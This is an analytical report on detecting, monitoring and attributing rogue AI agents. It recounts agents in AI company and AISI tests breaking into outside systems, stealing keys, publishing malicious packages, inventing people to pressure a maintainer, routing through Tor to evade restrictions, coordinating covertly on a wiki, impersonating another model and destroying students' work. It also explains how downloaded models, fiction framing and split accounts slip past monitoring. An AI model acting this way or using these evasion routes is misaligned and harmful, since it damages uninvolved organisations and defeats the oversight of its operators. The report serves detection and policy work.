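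The main reason for a legal duty is that the companies have a conflict of interest. A referral can reveal that a product helped somebody plan a killing, and customers may leave if they think the company reports people too readily. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining the safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". What happened inside OpenAI in June 2025 may come out in court, but a regulator with the power to inspect such decisions would not have to wait for a lawsuit.

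Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would not require companies to report users. If a user expresses an intention to hurt somebody, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to support that includes human contact, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the national police. Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots* reports that companies would also have to be open about their own reporting thresholds. As of 5 December 2026, a parliamentary committee was still considering the bill, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Current Canadian privacy law allows companies to disclose information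 in an emergency that threatens somebody's life, but does not require them to.

US federal law takes much the same position. The Stored Communications Act, which governs email and similar services, lets a provider give a user's messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. Companies must, however, report any images of child sexual abuse they find to a national clearing house.

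The European Union comes closest to imposing a duty to report threats. Under its Digital Services Act, a hosting service that learns of information suggesting a likely crime against somebody's life or safety must promptly tell the police or the courts. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's, since the crime need not be imminent. But the act defines hosting as storing information at a user's request, and whether that describes a chatbot is debatable. The act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but doesn't require them to report individual users to the police.

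A duty to report can produce a very large number of reports. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child abuse, about 300 times its rate of referrals for violence. Many of these reports may well be sound, because known abuse images can be matched automatically and possessing them is itself a crime. Violent language is much more ambiguous. If software flagged one in every 10,000 of 500 million users and the law punished companies for failing to report them, the police could receive 50,000 names, mostly of harmless people.

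In the United States, if the government makes a company search its users' messages, courts may treat this as a government search, which normally needs a warrant. Congress avoided this problem with child abuse images by requiring companies to report any they find without requiring them to search. A similar law on violent threats would leave companies that monitor their users with more to report and a greater risk of being sued than companies that don't. Legislators who want a duty to report would also need a lawful way to stop companies from avoiding it by monitoring less.

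People often compare AI companies with therapists. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the student and released him. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim. Many other states adopted similar rules.

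The Tarasoff case supports a duty to act, but it also shows that telling the police is not always enough. A therapist can also see the patient more often, arrange hospital treatment or warn the potential victim. An AI company usually knows much less about the user and may have no idea who the victim would be. Unlike a therapist, the company's reviewer has never met the person writing the messages, which may be fiction.

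Patients may also confide less if they know their therapist might report them. The economist Griffin Edwards compared US states in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients increased homicides by about 5 per cent. He suggested that patients stopped disclosing violent thoughts or that therapists avoided treating dangerous patients. An effect this large is surprising, since few killers are in therapy, and differences between states could have other causes. But the estimate is a reason not to assume that more reporting must save lives. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else, and if they stop, the chatbot can't calm them down or direct them to help.

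A narrow duty would avoid much of this harm. It could apply only to serious threats that a trained person had confirmed, allow referral to a crisis team as well as the police, and let a regulator see the cases companies decided not to report. The prosecutors' proposals already contain the first two parts. Dropping the requirement that a threat be imminent would help with cases like Tumbler Ridge, but only if the police or crisis team responded with something milder than an arrest.

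### What the companies cannot see

None of these rules would cover a model that runs on the user's own hardware. Meta, DeepSeek and other developers have released models that anyone can download. When a user runs one locally, the questions never leave the machine, so no company can flag or read them, and there is no account to close. DeepSeek, one of the companies that received the prosecutors' letter, could add human review to its own chat service but not to the copies people have already downloaded.

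Downloaded models that run on an ordinary computer may be too weak to carry out a long cyberattack. They could still help someone plan a shooting, because advice on weapons or the layout of a building takes far less ability. They may also refuse fewer requests, since users can retrain them to remove their safeguards.

A banned user can move to another company's online service, and the new company may not know about the ban. Others can describe their plans as fiction, spread their questions over several accounts or not mention what the answers are for. Reviewers can read everything such a person types and still find no threat.

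Company monitoring therefore works best on people who write openly about violence from accounts that can be traced to them. Some of these people are dangerous, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter was. A careful plotter who has read about the arrest in Florida has good reason to use a downloaded model instead.

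## The traces that a dangerous AI system leaves

A downloaded model sends nothing to an AI company, but it still has to run on a machine somewhere. To act over days or weeks, an agent also needs a program that turns the model's answers into actions, a place to store its notes, accounts on other people's systems and usually some money. Each of these can leave a trace, whether or not a person is directing the agent. Monitors can therefore look for the system itself without waiting for someone to type a threat.

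### What an agent needs

Bollinger and colleagues divide an agent into layers much like these:

| Need | How an agent may meet it | Trace it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Its operator's machines, rented servers, or machines it has broken into | Bills, heavy use of chips, servers that nobody ordered |
| A model | Requests to an AI company, or a downloaded copy | Address lookups and a stream of encrypted requests; for a copy, large files on a disk |
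| Memory | Files and databases that carry its notes from one session to the next | The notes themselves, or traffic to an outside store |
| Accounts and tools | Email, web browsers, code-sharing sites, links to other software | Registrations, access keys, login records, posts and edits |
| Money | Its operator's budget, or payments it arranges itself | Invoices, card payments, cryptocurrency transfers |

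An AI system often needs one resource to get another. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, describes a Claude model that needed an account on a software site during a hacking test. The account required an email address, which required a phone number, which cost money. The model failed to get the money and found a free email provider instead. Each attempt could have left a record with a different company.

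Money may not constrain a dangerous AI agent much. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce 5 million tokens (fragments of words) a day, costing about US$75. That is roughly US$27,000 a year, which a stolen card or hijacked account could cover for some time. A thousand such agents would cost US$75,000 a day, and somebody would probably question the bill. But an agent that breaks into other people's machines pays nothing, and one working inside a company can hide its costs among the company's.

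### Who holds the record

How much of these traces anyone can see depends on who runs each part of the system. An agent leaves the fullest record when a company runs it for its own use in a cloud account, with an AI company's model. Monitoring software stores the agent's steps and tool use, and the AI company usually logs the requests. Almost none of this is public, and outsiders learn something only if the company makes a mistake, such as leaving a dashboard open to the internet.

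Many companies instead buy a product with a built-in agent. The vendor holds the full record, and each customer gets a filtered report on its own use. If the agent goes wrong in the same way at hundreds of customers, only the vendor can see the pattern, and Bollinger and colleagues note that the vendor has no obligation to tell the customers.

In hybrid execution, as with Claude Code, the owner and the AI company each hold part of the record, and the carrier can see the connection between them. If the owner runs a downloaded model at home, there is no connection to an AI company for the carrier to see, and Bollinger and colleagues judge the traces visible from outside to be "close to zero". A software engineer told them that such an agent looks the same from outside as a person using the same computer, browser and connection.

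Many models are available for this purpose. Bollinger and colleagues cite a survey that found 8,608 collections of models with altered safety training on Hugging Face, with 43.1 million downloads in total. Altered models complied with 80 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2 per cent for unaltered models.

The company's cloud agent is nearly as hard for an outsider to see as the agent at home. But somebody holds a record of the cloud agent, and a court or regulator could demand that record. The best evidence of the agent at home may be a complaint from someone it has dealt with.

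### Twelve traces

Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in AI, cybersecurity and investigations that use public sources. They built their study around two scenarios. In the first, a "power-seeking agent" escapes from its developer, copies itself to outside servers and gathers computing power and money. In the second, which they call "institutional compromise", an organisation gives an agent wide powers and the agent gradually departs from what the organisation intended. Their example is a defence ministry's supply system that reroutes stock for efficiency and gives plausible explanations when anyone asks, until troops at the front run short.

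The escaped agent has to get what it needs from outside, so outsiders have some chance of noticing it. The ministry's agent already has everything it needs, and all its access is authorised, so an outsider could see only the consequences, such as contracts going to fewer and fewer suppliers. Bollinger and colleagues wanted detection funding to go first to the ministry scenario, because current systems already have the abilities it requires. Within a month, Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, and the escape scenario now looks less remote than it did to them.

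They rated twelve traces by how feasible it is to collect each one and how much it would help:

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, published by users, of an AI system disobeying or misleading them | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or skilled than the task requires | High | High |
| Traffic to the companies that run frontier models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is doing | Medium | High |
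| Unexpected outside connections, or copies of the system | Low (high with a regulator's access) | High |
| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Public code and leaked access keys | High | Medium |
| Entries in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Weaknesses in a vendor's security | Medium | Medium |
| Statistical habits, such as favourite web domains or odd phrasing | Medium | Medium |
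| Strange chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Activity at an inhuman pace or without breaks | Medium | Low |

These ratings are expert guesses. When Bollinger and colleagues wrote, they knew of no confirmed fully autonomous rogue attack to test them on, and only three of the 14 interviewees assessed the signs in an agent's behaviour. All three doubted that timing was a reliable sign, since ordinary attackers have long added random delays and an agent could limit its activity to office hours.

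The same three experts thought an agent's output was the best sign. A human attacker disguising a program might rename only a few variables, while an agent might disguise the whole program because it doesn't get tired or bored. An agent might also attack a trivial target with the skill of a state's hackers. This reasoning is plausible, but these signs show only that an AI did the work. A criminal who gives a lazy instruction to a capable agent would leave the same ones. As such agents become common, highly skilled attacks on trivial targets will also stop being unusual.

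The interviewees disagreed about whether to look for anything unusual or only for known patterns. One expert favoured flagging any abnormal behaviour, since nobody can write a rule for a threat that has never occurred. A security engineer said of years of attempts to automate this, "we never really succeeded at that", and preferred patterns that people had written from real attacks. Jonas and Harper raised a similar objection to searching for terrorists. There are also fewer real attacks to learn from than there could be, because security teams trying to stop an intruder do not usually record whether AI was involved.

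Statistical habits may deserve a higher rating than they got, at least when agents write in public. Reuters reported in September 2026 that researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German wiki for programmers. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the data to his own AI agent and had it search elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he and other volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, although most of the finds were small and many were unconfirmed. According to Business Today (2026), the wiki's moderator had noticed the posts on 2 June but took them for spam.

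### Traffic to the model companies

The cybersecurity director argues for watching this traffic because a frontier model needs at least eight chips, and some designs need 72 or more. Newer models strengthen the case because they get better results by doing more computation for each answer, so an agent that relies on one has to keep sending requests. Someone monitoring a network could list the internet addresses of companies that run such models and look for machines that contact them.

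Rogue agents are likely to be so rare that most of the machines picked out this way won't host one. Suppose 10 million machines regularly send automated requests to these companies, and ten of them host rogue agents. If the watcher picks out the busiest 0.1 per cent, that is 10,000 machines. Even if they include all ten hosts, the precision is only 0.1 per cent. The watcher would also miss any agent that works slowly.

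Monitoring for requests to AI companies works much better inside a single organisation. A hospital's network manager knows that the payroll server has no reason to contact an AI company, so even one such request is worth investigating. The manager can list the few machines that are allowed to use AI and block or investigate requests from all the others, whereas a national carrier has no such list for its customers.

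The chips don't have to belong to an AI company, either. Many cloud providers rent out eight-chip servers by the hour. Someone can load a downloaded model onto one, and the agent will then send its requests to a rented machine that isn't on any list. The best downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones, so this method misses agents nearly as capable as those it can find.

One interviewee said that the price of memory had tripled since 2024, which would push powerful AI further towards large data centres. That may keep highly capable agents out of people's homes, but they could still run on rented servers. The cloud provider is better placed than the carrier to detect them there, since it knows who is paying and how heavily the chips are being used, though it would have to distinguish an agent's work from that of thousands of other customers.

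A carrier would not have noticed the agent that broke into Hugging Face either. OpenAI was running the model itself, so the agent's requests to the model presumably never crossed the public internet.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

Published transcripts, the first trace in the table, are the only trace that anyone has yet collected on a large scale. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collects them through its Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains the method. The Observatory searches the transcripts for *scheming*, which the paper defines as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of the system's users or developers, and for related behaviour such as openly ignoring an instruction.

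The search covered posts on X that mentioned AI, included a word suggesting scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and carried either an image or a link to a shared chat. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, 3,391,950 posts met these criteria. A cheap language model discarded 94.6 per cent of them as irrelevant, leaving 183,420 that the researchers treated as possible reports with transcripts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. To score 5, a post had to show a transcript or screenshot that was better explained by scheming, or something like it, than by an ordinary mistake. The researchers merged duplicates among the 895 posts that reached 5 and counted 698 separate incidents.

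The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used free software library. When the volunteer in charge rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Another agent failed to start the model its user had asked for and impersonated that model for seven hours. The researchers found no catastrophic incidents, and most of the harm was small or reversible, though one coding agent destroyed a system that held two and a half years of students' work.

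Nearly three-quarters of the incidents (516) scored 5. If the researchers had required a 6, they would have reported 182 incidents instead of 698. They checked the scoring on 52 posts, where Claude's scores agreed with those of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But they had picked those 52 to include good examples of each behaviour, while in the real data only about one report in 200 qualified. If Claude wrongly passed 0.2 per cent of the other reports, about 365 of the 895 that qualified would be mistakes.

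Even an accurate transcript may not settle what happened, because an agent that deletes the wrong files, for example, may have misunderstood the request. Some of the evidence is also the model's visible reasoning, which does not always reflect how it reached its answer. The UK AI Security Institute finds that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Whether the incidents are really increasing

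The Observatory counted 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, a 4.9-fold rise. That is far too large to be chance, but it could have several causes. Let *U* be the number of tasks that people give to AI systems, *r* the share in which the system schemes or does something similar, *q* the share of those cases that a user posts with evidence, and *d* the share of those posts that the Observatory finds. Leaving aside false alarms, the count is:

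incidents = *U* × *r* × *q* × *d*

Only *r* describes how the systems behave. If use tripled and users became about 63 per cent more likely to post evidence, the count would rise 4.9-fold with no change in *r*.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues try to allow for this with two comparisons. Posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold over the same period, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so people were not simply complaining more. The share of reports with good evidence also nearly tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. These comparisons account reasonably well for a general rise in talk about AI, but they do not measure how much people used it. In those five months, companies released several new coding agents, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, appeared. An agent that can delete files gives its user more to report than a chatbot does. Shaffer Shane and colleagues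 say they cannot separate these causes because they do not know how many tasks ended without incident, a number that the AI companies have.

Later counts have the same weakness. *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (The News International, 2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* (0dev) gives 306 for July, which implies about 158 in June, and a total of 1,664 by August. The July figure is about 9.9 incidents a day, close to the 10.0 a day that the Observatory counted in the month to 12 March, although July may have been the highest calendar month so far. If those figures are right and the method has not changed, July brought the count back to its March level after a quieter June.

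The true number of incidents is certainly higher, because the search covers only one platform and many professionals cannot publish what happens at work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in September. Many of those presumably took place in the companies' own tests, so no customer could have posted a screenshot of them.

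The Observatory is still a clear improvement on older incident databases, which depend on news reports and so tend to miss technical failures that hurt nobody. The OECD's database has a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), for all of July's 300-odd cases. The Observatory's collection is a very useful source of examples, but measuring how fast the danger is growing also requires the companies' usage figures.

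### Decoy servers

*Honeypots*, decoy systems that look easy to break into, can catch agents that attack strangers, whereas waiting for users to complain will not. Security teams have long used them, and Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, adapted the idea to find AI attackers. Its decoy imitates a badly protected server. Nobody has an honest reason to log in, so almost every visitor is at least probing for weaknesses. Palisade therefore mostly avoids having to pick out rare attackers from innocent users, but it still has to find out which visitors are AI agents.

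The decoy first hides an instruction in the text it sends back to the visitor. An ordinary attack program ignores the instruction, but a language model reads it and may obey. A human intruder might also follow it, so the decoy then measures how quickly the reply comes. A model can answer an unexpected question faster than a person can read it and type.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) reports that the decoy recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential AI agents in its first three months. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard showed 16,629,593 attempts and 14 potential agents, which had passed the first test. Three of them had passed both tests, or about one in 5.5 million attempts. The 14 came from seven internet addresses, so there may be fewer than 14 separate attackers. The later 8.5 million attempts added six potential agents, so there was no sign of growth up to the end of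 2025.

This is a minimum, and perhaps a very low one. The test finds only agents that obey a stranger's hidden instruction, and developers are training their models not to do so. An attacker may also scan random servers with a simple program and use a model only once the program has found something worth attacking. The espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 targeted about 30 chosen organisations, so it would probably never have reached a random decoy. An attacker that passes both tests is very likely to be an AI system, but the decoy can't show whether a person sent it.

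### Warning levels

Governments that receive these signals need a way to decide how worried to be. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts list in advance the signs that would worry them, called indicators, and then record each piece of evidence that one has occurred. Making the list first makes it harder to explain away an awkward event later.

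The report, which the Institute for Security and Technology published, has seven indicators. Three concern misleading or exploiting people: scheming, deception and manipulation. The others are resisting shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation, and drifting away from safe behaviour over time. The evidence then determines a warning level:

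| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indicators in research or in use |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern across different settings |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
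| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and there is harm on a large scale |

In August 2026 the institute rated that summer's escapes from tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute at Level 2, because the incidents had reached real systems and shared one indicator, the acquisition of resources without permission. The same definitions could support a higher level. Several incidents with a shared pattern, involving two companies' models, seem to fit Level 3. By the institute's count, one case also combined three indicators, which is among the signs of Level 4. The short definitions do not say whether a level requires all of its conditions or only one.

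This matters if a government wants to tie a decision to a level, such as ordering a company to stop using a model, because the company could dispute the level. The scale also combines how often incidents happen with how bad they are, so a single disastrous escape could take the world from Level 1 to Level 5 in a day. Separate scales for frequency and harm would be clearer, but a frequency scale would need the usage figures that the Observatory lacks.

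A level also depends on how hard people are looking. Verma (2026), who co-wrote the report, argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. When the institute made its assessment on 6 August, agents had been posting on the German wiki for two months, but researchers recognised them only later that month.

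## Who notices a rogue agent, and how it is traced to its operator

The agents that outsiders recognised on the German wiki belonged to OpenAI. In July 2026, three organisations discovered rogue agents in other ways. Hugging Face caught agents intruding in its systems within days, but did not know whose they were. Anthropic searched records of old tests and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed strange traffic leaving one of its tests, in which an agent had been pressing a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

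### Who noticed, and how soon

Hugging Face was already using a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security logs. Several signals together revealed the intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruder. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, which runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The actions averaged one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. Most of them failed, as Fortune (2026) reported, but the agents could keep trying.

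The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The agents also first got into Hugging Face's production systems that day. The company has since changed its alarms so that a serious signal reaches an engineer within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

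An analyst who spent one minute on each action in the log would need about 37 working days to read it. Hugging Face used AI agents instead, and they finished in hours. It first tried leading commercial models, but the requests contained large volumes of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen access keys in the log from leaving the company. Downloaded models are a problem for anyone who monitors users through AI companies, but in this case one was very useful to the victim of an attack.

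On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had caused the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began looking for hacking tests in which a model had reached the internet. By the next day it had found all three incidents, the earliest from April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and that Claude had got into real systems in six of them, or about one in 23,500. In the most serious incident, Claude took passwords and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

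Anthropic had told Claude that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration, Claude did have access. The company therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the model's aims. Claude still fits the definition of a rogue agent used here in these incidents, because nobody had authorised attacks on real organisations.

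Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. In another incident, Claude published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. The public registry's security software removed the package automatically, apparently without anyone realising that an AI agent had put it there. Any incidents that Anthropic's search missed may well still be unknown.

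AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but did not expect them to use it against strangers. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused without needing to know whether a person or a program had written the code.

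AISI itself noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began. Its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

| Case | Who noticed | First known action | When they noticed | When the operator became known |
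|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim, from its security logs | 9 July | About 13 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic's tests | The operator, from stored test records | April | 23–24 July | At once |
| AISI's test | The operator, from unusual traffic | 25 July | 28 July | At once |
| German wiki | Outside researchers, searching the web | 24 May | Late August | 5 September, when OpenAI confirmed it |

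OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into at least four organisations between them, and Hugging Face is the only one that has reported noticing. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Hugging Face was an unusual target because it is an AI company that defends itself with AI. Most organisations have no AI defences and may learn of an intrusion only if the agent's operator tells them.

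### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop its agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, gives the dates of several warning signs and of the investigation that followed:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm; staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
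| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that someone has taken administrator control of an internal server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 9–13 July | The 17,600 recovered actions take place |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it does not know which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
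| 19 July | Another alarm at OpenAI leads staff to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find that it matches |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Attribution came 11 days after the first recovered action. But people or software at OpenAI had noticed something wrong three times before the intrusion began, so the company's main failure was in interpreting these signals. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response.

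OpenAI also had an automatic reviewer that might have helped. The company uses it in its products to check what agents do, but had not applied it to these tests. When staff later ran it on records from the incident, it flagged many of the dangerous actions.

### Why attribution is hard

The agents in the Hugging Face case worked through other people's accounts. They used access keys that Hugging Face users had exposed by mistake and stored files in an account belonging to another company's customer. They also took over a machine that someone was renting from the cloud company Modal. An investigator who looked up the owner of any of these would have found an innocent person.

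Much of the activity also came from a swarm of short-lived machines, whose records often disappear when they shut down. Hugging Face could reconstruct as much as it did only because its engineers recovered some of the agent's own logs from an outside machine while fighting off the intrusion.

Identifying the model does not usually identify the operator either, because many people use the same one. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes criminals who ran most of their attacks with Claude Code and some with OpenAI's Codex. An agent running on Claude might belong to Anthropic, one of its customers or somebody using a stolen account. The main model in the Hugging Face case existed only inside OpenAI, so recognising it would have identified the operator. But outsiders had no examples of its work to compare with the intruder's.

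OpenAI and Hugging Face established the connection by comparing what they had found. OpenAI discovered Hugging Face access keys among files its agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those keys. The match wasn't conclusive, because the agents had found some of their keys on the open internet, where another thief could have found them too. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. But the server's name could have meant that somebody had broken into OpenAI, so the companies needed OpenAI's own records to confirm the connection.

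On the German wiki, about half of the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, according to tbreak. Much of the traffic came through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses, and researchers saw repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the activity began. Anyone can choose a name or rent a machine from Azure, so the employees' visits were probably the best clue. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own, but a hostile operator would have every reason not to help. On most of the other websites where volunteers have found likely agent activity, no one has traced it to a company, Axios reports.

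### What attribution changes

Hugging Face could expel the intruder without knowing who was responsible. By 16 July it had fixed the weaknesses and replaced the affected keys. But only the operator could shut down the agents, and OpenAI's tests continued for six days after the last recovered action. If the intrusion had been traced to OpenAI earlier, OpenAI could have stopped them sooner.

Attribution also determines who may have to answer for the damage. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before anyone outside OpenAI could say that it came from a company's test. After OpenAI came forward, a congressional subcommittee asked it for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records.

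Schneier, a security researcher, asks why the US government isn't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet after a student, Robert Morris, released it in 1988. Morris had not meant to cause damage, but a court convicted him because he had intended to enter other people's computers without permission. OpenAI describes its agents' actions as unintended. If that is true, the comparison fails because OpenAI lacked the intent that led to Morris's conviction. A civil claim for negligence would not require that intent, and the warnings that OpenAI's staff failed to act on would matter a great deal.

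Schneier also thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. A mistaken attribution could cause one too. For several days after Hugging Face's announcement, the public evidence did not rule out a foreign state.

### Four remedies and the Hugging Face case

An *agent identifier* is a label attached to an agent's actions so that others can see which system is acting and who is responsible for it, like a car's number plate. Alan Chan and colleagues developed the idea in two 2024 papers, *Visibility into AI Agents* and *IDs for AI Systems*. An identifier could also link to information about the system, such as past incidents involving it.

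Agent identifiers would probably have done little for Hugging Face. OpenAI intended its agents to stay inside a closed test, so it had no obvious reason to label them for outsiders. The agents also acted through other people's accounts and machines, where an identifier could easily have been lost. Identifiers might have been more useful in Anthropic's tests, because Claude had open internet access and its victims could have seen whom to contact. But identifiers in logs help only if someone reads the logs, and the two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the activity.

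*Signed web traffic* makes a label hard to forge. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Its agent signs each request with the secret key, and the signature covers the website's address and a time limit. The website checks the signature with the published key. A valid signature proves that somebody holding the operator's secret key sent this request to this site within the time allowed, but not that the request is harmless.

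Signing agents' requests is the most widely deployed of the technical remedies. OpenAI has signed its ChatGPT agent's requests since 2025, and Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, can check such signatures. Fuller identifiers, which would include information about each agent's history, are still mostly proposals.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not using the signed ChatGPT product. Hugging Face also could not treat every unsigned program as hostile, because programmers constantly use ordinary scripts to download models and data from it. Signatures can still narrow a search. Suppose a site has a million automated visitors, of which ten are hostile, and 90 per cent of the harmless ones sign their requests. The site can set those aside and look for the ten among about 100,000, which raises the share of hostile visitors in the group it searches tenfold.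 It would still need another way to tell them from the remaining harmless visitors.

*Customer checks* would require cloud providers to establish who is renting their machines, as banks must do for their account holders. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, but the Biden administration left office a year later without finalising the rule. Many providers ask for little more than an email address and a working payment card to open an ordinary account, and the card can be stolen.

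Such checks would have led Hugging Face to the innocent customer whose machine the agents had taken over. OpenAI, a well-known company, would have passed any check. The remedy suits the wiki case better, because Microsoft could presumably have worked out which customer was using the Azure addresses in the public logs. But it might not have told a group of volunteers without a legal order.

Of the four remedies, only *shared incident reports* clearly helped. Hugging Face's public announcement led OpenAI to contact it the next day, and the two companies matched their evidence three days later. OpenAI's announcement then prompted a search in which Anthropic found three more incidents. A faster private exchange might have saved several days. If Hugging Face had circulated the name of the outside storage account as soon as it found the account, OpenAI could have searched its own records for that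 name.

OpenAI might also have warned Hugging Face much earlier if its staff had followed up on what they saw in May. OpenAI's agents were already using exposed Hugging Face keys on 26 May, although the company has found no evidence connecting that activity to the July intrusion.

### The gaps in incident reporting

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay but sets no fixed deadline. OpenAI has signed a code of practice that allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies two gaps. No clear deadline applies when an agent misbehaves without causing measurable harm, as on the wiki. The duties also begin only when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model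 mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

A company can report only the incidents it notices, and it may be slow to report those. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki for weeks before the company said anything publicly. The Commission has confirmed that it received OpenAI's report but would not say when it arrived.

OpenAI has since adopted a voluntary reporting policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it posted on 16 September with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. But OpenAI is still reporting on itself. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wants independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. These experts would be able to run the models involved and examine the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,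 METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

Public databases are a poor substitute for such access. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that reports based on public information leave out an agent's reasoning and browser history, which may explain why it acted as it did. Basic facts can also be wrong. The edits in the wiki case began in May 2026, but the OECD's incident monitor has two entries for the case, with AI-written summaries, that give earlier dates. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the activity to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024.

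### Whether identifiers would end anonymity

If websites required identifiers from all automated visitors, people who use agents to browse could lose their anonymity. Someone might want an agent to look up a disease or an opposition party without revealing their identity to the website. A criminal could still leave the identifier off, steal one or go through somebody else's machine.

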